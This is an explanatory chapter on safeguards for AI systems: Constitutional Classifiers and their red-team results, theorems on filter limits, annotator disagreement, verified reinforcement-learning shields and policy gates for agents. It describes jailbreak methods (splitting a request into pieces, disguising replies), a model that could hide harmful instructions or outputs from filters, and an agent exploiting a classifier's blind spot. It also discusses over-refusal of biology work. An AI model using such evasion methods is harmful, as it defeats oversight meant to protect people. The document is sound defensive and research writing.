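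Real misses are seldom independent, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake in similar situations. Whether this helps depends on the agent. Suppose the classifier always misses one of 100 kinds of dangerous action and catches the rest. An agent that picks one kind at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of ever getting through, compared with 63% if the misses were independent. An agent that tries different kinds and remembers what worked will eventually find the gap, such as the corner of the Road Runner screen, and then get through every time. The miss rate measured on the original examples is still 1%, but the miss rate on this agent's actions is close to 100%.

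### Constitutional Classifiers

Users do most of the searching for gaps in a deployed chatbot's safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it past those safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

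People write principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that list permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model that hasn't been trained to be harmless then writes requests and replies of both kinds. The developers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them in the style of known attacks. This can bring ρ in the labour formula down to about 2, because the developers can produce as many harmful examples as harmless ones. Human judgment now enters mostly through the wording of the principles, and the classifier learns a language model's interpretation of them.

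One classifier screens what the user sends, and another checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team trained improved classifiers. In an automated test using attacks that the classifiers had not trained on, the guarded model refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. The improved classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation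 needed for replies by 23.7%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, reports the same improvement as a fall in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

At a success rate of 4.4%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Sharma and colleagues argue that one success would not be a disaster, because a non-expert who wanted to build a weapon would need detailed answers to many different questions and couldn't tell if one was wrong. They therefore see the main danger as a *universal* jailbreak, a strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a field. According to Anthropic, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first version.

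Further testing found two broad kinds of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the model puts them back together. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply so that it looks harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This helped, but it took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers.

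The developers reduce the computation needed by checking in two stages. In the latest version, all traffic is screened by a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a check by the larger classifier, so the developers can set the probe's threshold low.

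The table gives the results for the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Added compute (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
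| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and clear. By Anthropic's estimate, the latest version adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run a model. The gain in robustness is harder to judge from such small counts. If the oldest and newest designs were equally robust, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in some rounds. The strongest evidence for the new design may be that nobody found a universal jailbreak against it in about 1,700 hours.

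Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the new architecture explains only part of that drop, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with newly calibrated thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The 0.05% figure also includes correct refusals, so the share of wrong refusals must be somewhat lower.

A low average refusal rate across all traffic can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. The classifier may block a biologist several times a day even if most people never notice a refusal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its newer models by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

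### Limits on separate filters

Both kinds of attack on the old classifiers worked because the model could decode something the filter could not. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no fast prompt filter can prevent such attacks.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device for hiding a message. Making the puzzle is quick, but opening it takes a long calculation that nobody can shorten. The argument runs as follows:

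1. Ordinary prompts vary a great deal. One can picture them as the output of a simple language model that picks each word partly at random.
2. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the puzzle's digits in place of the random numbers. The resulting prompt reads like any other.
3. A specially built model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
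4. A filter with much less computing time cannot solve the puzzle. It also cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one, since that would amount to breaking the cryptography. If it lets ordinary prompts through, it lets this one through too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internal workings, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. They also prove stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share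 a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time than the model will fail, as long as the filter cannot break the encryption.

Filters on the model's replies have more information to use, and the result for them is narrower. Ball and colleagues imagine an oracle that measures how harmful any reply is, but which neither the model nor the filter can consult. They show that a malicious model can produce replies that are harmful by the oracle's measure but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. This applies only where harm is hard to recognise. They note that output filters are otherwise "trivial to construct". A reply that states a forbidden recipe in plain words would be an easy case. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

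The oracle always gives an answer, so the theorem covers harms that are hard to detect, but not harms that people disagree about even when they know the facts. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this line of work by studying systems that combine limited filters with training that can make harmful replies rarer but never rules any out.

The latest Constitutional Classifiers only partly fit these assumptions. The exchange classifier checks the reply as well as the prompt, and by then the model has done any decoding. The probe reads the model's internal computations, which the filters in the theorems cannot do. The prompt theorem therefore does not show that the system must fail, though these differences do not prove that it will work.

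Cunningham and colleagues, who develop these filters, begin from the premise that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and they measure how long it takes people to find a way through. Participants reported needing an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal attacks on the old design. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attacks also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kinds described above lowered a model's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. On this view, a filter is worth having if it makes attacks too slow, or the resulting answers too poor, for most attackers, even if a determined expert could still succeed.

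This is a reasonable defence against people with limited time, but it has two weak points. First, only the first attacker has to find the method, and anyone who receives it later can use it with almost no effort until the developers close the gap. Automated tools can also make the search easier. With their help and a lot of effort, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe. Second, the defence offers little protection when the search is part of training a model against a judge, because the developer then supplies the attempts, as with the Road Runner agent, which had 16 million frames in which to find its corner.

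### Whose judgment the classifier learns

All the figures for these classifiers depend on the verdicts of some other judge. Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to grade whether an attack had succeeded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations after replying. This layer flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can be wrong too, so the 78% measures agreement between two trained models. Finding out how often either is right requires asking people, who disagree with one another.

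For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 Americans remained, each of whom had judged every conversation on 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's judgment of the conversation counted as unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A classifier that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore differ from the experts' labels on about a third of these conversations.

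These conversations were provocative, and people agree more on ordinary ones. But high agreement can mislead when violations are rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 93% of the exchanges they checked, yet one marked 161 as harmful and the other only 103. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *DisaBench* (2026) reported an average kappa of only 0.31 on harms to disabled people, and its annotators disagreed on 27% of the 525 prompts and replies. After a fifth person settled the disputes, the overall rate of harm was 23.6%, compared with 17.5% among the undisputed cases.

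Some of this disagreement is error. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels in DICES. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user said, although they were asked to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark, and the guidelines did not say whether this was good enough. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

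More detailed rules reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long documents of rulings on edge cases, with over 300 lines for harassment alone. Three people who used these documents to label conversations still disagreed on 23 in 1,000 for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. Three language models with the same documents disagreed on 14, 38 and 84. The people had often confused neighbouring categories or reacted to alarming words without applying the rules. So a language model may well apply a long rulebook more consistently than people do, but that doesn't mean the rulebook draws the line in the right place. Berlin and Swanda leave a person to decide where the line belongs, for example whether criticism of a public figure's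 work counts as harassment. Hart called this freezing the meaning of a rule, and Oesterling and colleagues similarly observe that clarifying a policy often means making a normative choice.

Most developers settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote, which affects what the classifier learns. Let p(x) be the share of people who would call conversation x a violation. A classifier trained on every individual vote learns to estimate p(x), while one trained on majority labels learns to estimate the chance that most of a panel would call x a violation. The two are almost the same when p(x) is near 0 or 1, but they differ more in the middle range. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also found a lot of disagreement in the middle range. In that study, 100 people rated each of 150 requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and opinions diverged most on requests of middling to fairly high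 harm.

Majority labels are still useful for training. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, but a model trained on their combined labels did slightly better than one trained on the original labels. However, majority labels leave out the minority's view. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had recognisable objections to conversations that the majority called safe, and a classifier trained on the majority's labels would not learn those objections. Li and colleagues saw a similar loss when they used GPT-4.1 to predict individual ratings. Its average error was 26 points without examples. Adding examples of the group's average ratings reduced the error only to 25, while examples of the person's own ratings reduced it to 20.

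Suppose 40% of people would label the second reminder about the midnight discount "pressure". If the retailer asks three people at random, a majority will choose that label 35% of the time, so the training data will contain both labels for conversations like this one. With 101 people, a majority will choose it only about 2% of the time. The labels will be more consistent, and the classifier will score well against them. But it will allow the second reminder with high confidence, even though 40% of people would still call it pressure.

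## Verified reinforcement learning: proofs about a controller

A classifier's measured error rate doesn't show how it behaves in untested cases. Engineers can sometimes do better for machines that move, such as cars, trains and aircraft, because they can write down the laws of motion that govern them. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can then confirm that a controller never causes a collision at any speed or distance in the model. Fulton and Platzer (2018) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* how to carry such a proof over to an agent that is still learning.

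The engineers first describe the system as a *hybrid program*, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. One part, ctrl, contains the choices open to the controller. The other, plant, describes how the world moves until the next decision. For a car on a straight road, the plant is p′ = v, v′ = a, so position changes at the rate of the speed and speed changes at the rate of the acceleration. The safety claim then has the form

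init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, safe holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. A shield gets a similar result from a finite list of states, but this proof uses formulas, so it can cover continuous speeds and positions.

The controller in the proof is *nondeterministic*, meaning that it gives the conditions under which each action is permissible instead of picking one. For a car, it might permit braking at any time and acceleration only when there is enough room. The proof covers every learner that keeps to those conditions, and the learner can still look for the fastest or most comfortable way to drive.

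The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition J with three properties:

- J holds in every initial state.
- Every state that satisfies J is safe.
- If J holds before a round of control and motion, it still holds afterwards.

By induction, the system then stays safe forever.

### Room to brake

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) works this out for a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles. The robot may accelerate only if

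v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) < d,

where v is its speed, d the distance to the nearest obstacle, B the braking it can count on, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions.

Take a car with v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed, 40 m. The second is the extra distance needed if the car accelerates for 0.1 s. In that time it travels 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, which adds 0.80 m to its stopping distance. The car needs about 42.8 m in total, so it may accelerate at 43 m but must brake at 42 m.

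The invariant is d > v²/(2B), which means the car always has room to stop. Full braking preserves it because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as d. Acceleration preserves it because the 42.8 m includes the distance the car covers before the next decision and the longer stopping distance that follows.

Only v and d come from measurements. A, B and ε are assumptions, and so is the obstacle staying still. The proof treats A, B and ε as symbols, so it holds for any car, but somebody has to choose values that hold for the real car. If a wet road reduced the braking to 4 m/s², a car that accelerated when the obstacle was just over 42.8 m away would need 53.0 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though every step of the proof would still be valid.

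The engineers also had to decide what "safe" meant. According to the 2016 paper, an informal requirement such as "a robot should not collide with obstacles" leaves some room for interpretation, while a formula leaves none. For obstacles that move at up to V metres per second, the required distance grows by V(ε + (v + Aε)/B). A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s adds 6.2 m, for a total of 49.0 m. Even this distance gives only *passive* safety, in which the robot has stopped before any contact but somebody may still walk into it. In *passive friendly* safety, the robot also leaves the other party enough room to stop, and under the paper's definition the other party is to blame if they fail to do so. Choosing between these definitions involves a judgment about responsibility, but once the engineers have chosen, they can decide every case from speeds and distances.

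### Two monitors

The proof is about a model, so the running system has to check that the learner and the world both match it. A tool called ModelPlex derives two formulas for these checks from the proved model. Before each action, the *controller monitor* tests whether the proved controller would permit it. After the action, the *model monitor* tests whether the world changed as the model's equations predict. For example, if the car started at speed v and accelerated at rate A for t seconds, its speed should have risen by At and its position changed by vt + At²/2.

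As long as the model monitor passes, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe, including during training. If the model monitor fails, their learner may take any action, because the latest observation contradicts the model that the proof assumed, and even the permitted actions are no longer guaranteed to be safe. They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes.

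They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they started the car from each of 12,848 states in which it could still avoid a crash. An ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them. The monitored learner never crashed, as the proof guaranteed, but it lost the other car from 12,375 states and followed well from only 473. That was still better than the ordinary learner, which followed well from 72.

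In a second test, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model does not allow. When this happened 5% of the time, the monitored learner crashed from 5 states and the ordinary one from 10,561. When it happened half the time, the monitored learner crashed from 41 states, or from 34 if it got an extra reward for returning to modelled states.

### Distances from a camera

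The monitors in these tests received exact positions from the simulator. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) replaced those positions with estimates from images. They trained an object detector on synthetic pictures, which they made by pasting one image of each object onto a background in different places and at different angles. At every step, the detector locates the hazards and the monitor checks the proposed action against their estimated positions. If the action is unsafe, the system substitutes a randomly chosen safe one. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector was not trained to recognize.

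The table compares this system with the same learning algorithm without a monitor. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, no monitor | Unsafe actions, monitor | Final reward, no monitor | Final reward, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
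| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the rule, because hitting an obstacle produces new messes and the agent is rewarded for cleaning them up. The monitor blocks the collision however much reward it would bring.

The proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds a fixed distance, which its formulas add as a margin. If the estimated distance in the braking example could be wrong by half a metre, the car would need an estimate above 43.3 m before accelerating. Hunt and colleagues call this assumption strong. They knew of no way to verify that a detector stays within such a bound, and of no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. For instance, a half-metre margin does not help if the detector misses a pedestrian completely. Hunt and colleagues also took speed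 and heading from separate sensors, so the camera supplied only part of what the proof needed.

A learned judge can therefore supply a variable in a proof, on the condition that its errors have a known limit.

### Parameters that the system learns as it runs

Engineers who don't know exactly how well a car brakes can assume the worst, but if B could be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the car would then have to keep 53.0 m clear instead of 42.8 m. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from the worst-case value and improves it while running. The safety proof uses a symbolic bound, such as "braking is at least b", and holds for any correct value of b. As measurements come in, the system raises b and the shield permits more actions. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, a fallback such as full braking replaces it.

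Measurements are noisy, so any new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure they will accept, and every new bound uses some of it. Once the budget runs out, the system keeps the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues proved that a whole run stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget, provided the environment fits the model's assumptions.

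The agent learns when to use the budget and how to combine measurements. Averaging n equally weighted readings divides the random error by √n, but readings from far down the track are less informative about the slope at the current position. The agent must make these choices without seeing the values of the readings, and it may not reuse a reading in a later round. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable readings and discard the rest, and the stated probability of failure would be wrong.

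In one simulation, a train had to stop before a fixed point on tracks of unknown slope. Without a shield, it scored 10.0 but crashed about 100 times in training. A shield that always assumed the worst slope prevented all crashes but lowered the score to 5.8. The adaptive shield also prevented all crashes, and the train scored 9.1. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the unshielded agent crashed about 990 times in training and 25 times in testing. The adaptively shielded agent never crashed and scored 6.6, compared with 6.7 for the unshielded agent.

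These shields take expert work. The four case studies required 32 proofs. The prover could complete 27 with trivial help or none, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

In another case study, part of the constraint itself is unknown. A robot has to cross a river at night without falling in, but it does not know where the bridge is. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With a shield that could not learn, it never crossed. So a method based on exact proofs can handle a constraint that nobody can fully evaluate at the start, as long as measurements can narrow down the missing fact. Measurements cannot settle borderline cases of the pressure rule in this way, because those cases have no missing fact to find.

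### Neural certificates

In all these proofs, a person has to find the invariant. For the braking car it is one line of algebra, but for a walking robot controlled by a neural network, people may be unable to guess it. Researchers can instead train another network, called a *neural certificate*, which guarantees safety if it satisfies certain conditions in every state.

The simplest kind is a barrier function h, which assigns a number to each state s and satisfies three conditions:

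1. h(s) < 0 in every initial state.
2. h(s) ≥ 0 in every forbidden state.
3. If h(s) < 0, then h(s′) < 0 for every possible next state s′.

The system starts where h is below zero and can never cross to the positive side, which contains the forbidden states. The braking invariant has this form, with h = v²/(2B) − d.

When chance affects the outcome, a *reach-avoid supermartingale* can show that the system reaches a target without first entering a forbidden state, with probability at least p. It is a function V with these properties:

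1. V(s) ≥ 0 everywhere.
2. V(s) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every forbidden state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V(s) is below 1/(1 − p), the average value of V after the next step is lower than V(s) by at least some fixed amount.

For p = 99%, the forbidden states have values of at least 100. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and falls on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. It also can't fall forever, so the system must eventually arrive somewhere.

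Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor, with its charging dock in cell 0 and a staircase in cell 5. Each step takes it towards the dock with probability 0.8 and towards the stairs with probability 0.2. Let V = 3ˣ⁻¹ in cell x, so V is 1 at the start and 81 at the stairs. From any cell between the two, the average next value is

0.8 × V/3 + 0.2 × 3V ≈ 0.87V.

V falls by about 13% per step on average, so the robot's chance of falling down the stairs is at most 1/81, or 1.2%. The true chance is about 0.3%. Finding a suitable V takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes one short sum, because each condition concerns a single state or step, even though the safety claim covers runs of any length.

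Developers typically train a certificate network by penalising it at sampled states where it breaks a condition. A verifier then searches the whole state space for remaining failures, which become new training examples. The safety guarantee depends only on the final check, so even a crude training method is acceptable if the resulting network passes.

The final check can be very demanding. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or expensive computation. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that shields and neural certificates need an accurate model of whatever matters to safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains. Certificates also need an exact description of the forbidden states, because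 the second condition of the barrier function and the third of the supermartingale apply to all of them. Somebody still has to define a violation, even when training finds the invariant.

### A neural network inside the specification

One way to define a violation without writing it out is to let a network do it. Consider the rule that a car must slow down when it sees a stop sign. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, with every position, angle and colour it might have. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a separate *specification network* g to recognise stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes

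if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

for every image x.

A solver can check this rule because a network is a collection of simple equations. In the networks that Xie and colleagues tested, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The solver combines the equations for f and g and searches for an image for which g outputs "yes" but f does not output "decelerate". If it proves that no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image.

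Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks that classified handwritten digits or German traffic signs. The traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. They tested three properties:

- whenever g detects a given class, f outputs that class;
- f is confident about images that resemble its training data;
- f and g compute nearly the same function.

The solver proved the first property for every traffic-sign network, which accounts for 50 of the tasks. It found a counterexample in nearly all the other tasks. No digit network satisfied any of the properties.

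The 50 successful proofs establish that f agrees with g, not that f recognises traffic signs, because these tests used g's output in place of the true label. If g misses stop signs covered in snow, the car may drive past them and the theorem still holds. If g never outputs "yes", the theorem holds for every car. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

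Later work extends what such specifications can express. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a language for rules such as "if the classifier predicts a truck, the image contains wheels more strongly than ears", which test whether a prediction has a sensible basis. *Vehicle* (2024) proposes a way to connect proofs about a network to proofs about the system around it. An engineer would write the requirement once, in terms such as a car's position in a cross-wind. The tool would translate it for the network verifier, then pass the verifier's result to a theorem prover that handles the rest of the system.

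Suppose the maker of a driverless taxi wants to prove that the car treats its passenger with respect. It could train a network r, with an output between 0 and 1, on people's ratings of cabin recordings, and replace "distance above zero" with "r above 0.5". The theorem prover would then need equations for how r changes when the car speaks, takes a detour or refuses to stop. The laws of motion predict distances, but no comparable law predicts a passenger's reactions, so nobody can show that an invariant still holds after the next round.

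A claim about a single step is more feasible to prove. If f(x) is the car's response to a situation x, a solver could try to prove that r(x, f(x)) > 0.5 for every x, at least for small networks. This would show that everything the car does gets a passing score from r. But if r scores polite wording rather than respect, a courteous refusal to let the passenger out may also pass, and the proof would still be valid.

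Such a proof could still be useful. A failed attempt produces a specific situation in which f and r disagree, and people can then decide which network is wrong. A successful proof rules out every response that r would reject, which testing cannot do. But if the maker keeps retraining f until the proof succeeds, the retraining may push f towards responses that r wrongly approves, much as training pushed the Road Runner agent into the corner where its classifier failed. If a regulator supplied an official r, agreement between f and r would have a legal meaning, but this would also freeze the rule in Hart's sense.

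Hunt and colleagues could allow for the detector's mistakes by adding a margin to the distance. The taxi maker might try the same by requiring r to be above 0.6 and assuming that r is never wrong by more than 0.1. For borderline treatment, though, the maker would first have to choose a panel whose ratings count as the truth. It could then measure r's error on recordings the panel has rated. But the proof needs a limit on the error in every possible situation, and no panel can rate them all.

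## Written policies translated into logic for AI agents

Company policies are easier to express in logic than respect for a passenger, because much of what they mention, such as dates, prices and ticket types, is already in a database. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to translate a written policy into formal rules, then check an agent's answers or tool calls against those rules.

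Suppose an airline has this policy: a refund is due if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking and the flight is at least seven days away, or if the customer has a compelling reason. A translator might write it as

refund ↔ (t_cancel − t_book ≤ 24 hours ∧ t_depart − t_cancel ≥ 7 days) ∨ compelling(r),

where each t is a time, r is the reason the customer gives, and ↔ means "exactly when". The two time conditions are exact checks, since a program can read the three times from the booking record and subtract. For compelling(r), the formula supplies only a name. Some person or model has to read the customer's reason and enter "true" or "false".

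The formula does show when that entry matters. A *solver* is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. It can leave compelling(r) blank and still conclude that a customer who cancels after 20 hours, ten days before the flight, gets a refund. If another customer cancels after three days to attend a sister's wedding, the refund depends entirely on compelling(r).

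The translation also settled whether to count the seven days from the booking or from the cancellation, which the English left open. The formula counts from the cancellation. If somebody books a flight seven days and six hours ahead, then cancels ten hours later, the flight is less than seven days away, so the formula allows a refund only if the reason is compelling. The airline may have meant to count from the booking.

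### Checking a chatbot's answers

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. The company prepares the rules in advance:

1. The system splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules.
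2. The system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy model, M.
3. Experts can then read the rules in structured English, try test questions, and have a solver look for contradictions.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language-model calls each translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. The answer is *valid* if C must be true given M and P, *invalid* if C must be false, and *satisfiable* if it could be either. If P contradicts M, the finding is *impossible*.

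One example shows why a solver is useful. A park offers seniors a 40% discount, which falls to 25% if they pay partly with credits, and it sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two Claude models acting as judges agreed, because the larger discount gives a price of $35.75. The solver found that buying $15 of credits brings the total to $35.34.

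Amazon's team tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, of which 377 were correct. They made most of the others by removing a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory answers. They ran each pair three times, using policy models that no person had reviewed. These are Amazon's figures, except for the last column, which follows from them:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
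|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Amazon's headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", meaning that only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The strictest version's approvals are wrong only slightly less often than those of a model that reads the policy directly, and it approves far fewer correct answers. Amazon defends this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay and the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person.

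Human review seems to help. In a test on Ryanair's refund policy, the system at first approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several person-hours of review, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But the test was small, and the team had held back only about a third of the questions from the review. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Checking an agent's actions

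Other systems check what an agent does. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that allows or blocks each tool call. Someone first writes a list of conditions that a program can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy". A language model then matches each clause of the policy to a condition and to the tools that the clause should govern. The system runs this step five times and keeps the rules that most runs produce. While the agent works, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot unlock a refund by claiming that the customer agreed to it.

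Before the vote, a fixed program checks whether each rule can work. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One candidate required authentication before any action, which blocked the two tools that perform authentication. The program takes less computation than a solver because it needs only the rule, the tools' specifications and two small tables. However, it cannot check whether a rule means the same as the clause it came from.

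Yu and colleagues, who work for the company Corners, tested the gate on τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. They report that the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. Chance could explain that increase. Each of the gate's decisions takes microseconds and needs no language model.

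Such a gate could enforce the time conditions in the refund policy, but it would have to send every request that depended on a "compelling reason" to a person or a model, because it could not judge whether a reason was compelling.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does let models fill in such predicates. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in linear temporal logic, the same language as the water-tank specification. When the agent proposes an action, the system finds the relevant rules and determines whether each predicate is true by searching the agent's history, calling classifiers or asking a model a yes-or-no question. A program then checks each rule.

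The final verdict is a weighted one. With the predicates fixed, the system assigns one probability to a world in which the agent acts and another to a world in which it doesn't:

P(world) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in that world).

It permits the action if P(act) − P(don't act) is at least a threshold ε. If the action breaks one rule of weight 2 and changes nothing else, the difference is −0.76. If the rule has weight 0.2, the difference is only −0.10. With ε = −0.2, the second action would go ahead even though the program had found a violation. The weights come from training, and Chen and colleagues use them because some extracted rules may be inaccurate or matter less than others.

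They tested the system on about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent, many of them under attack, with human-reviewed labels. It classified 90% to 92% of the runs correctly, depending on the type of attack, with false positive rates of 4.0% to 5.6%. GPT-4o alone, with the whole policy in its prompt, classified 73% to 76% correctly. The system used about ten GPT-4o queries and took 31 to 34 seconds per run, compared with one query and about 6.5 seconds for GPT-4o alone.

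### Wrong formulas, wrong facts and open policies

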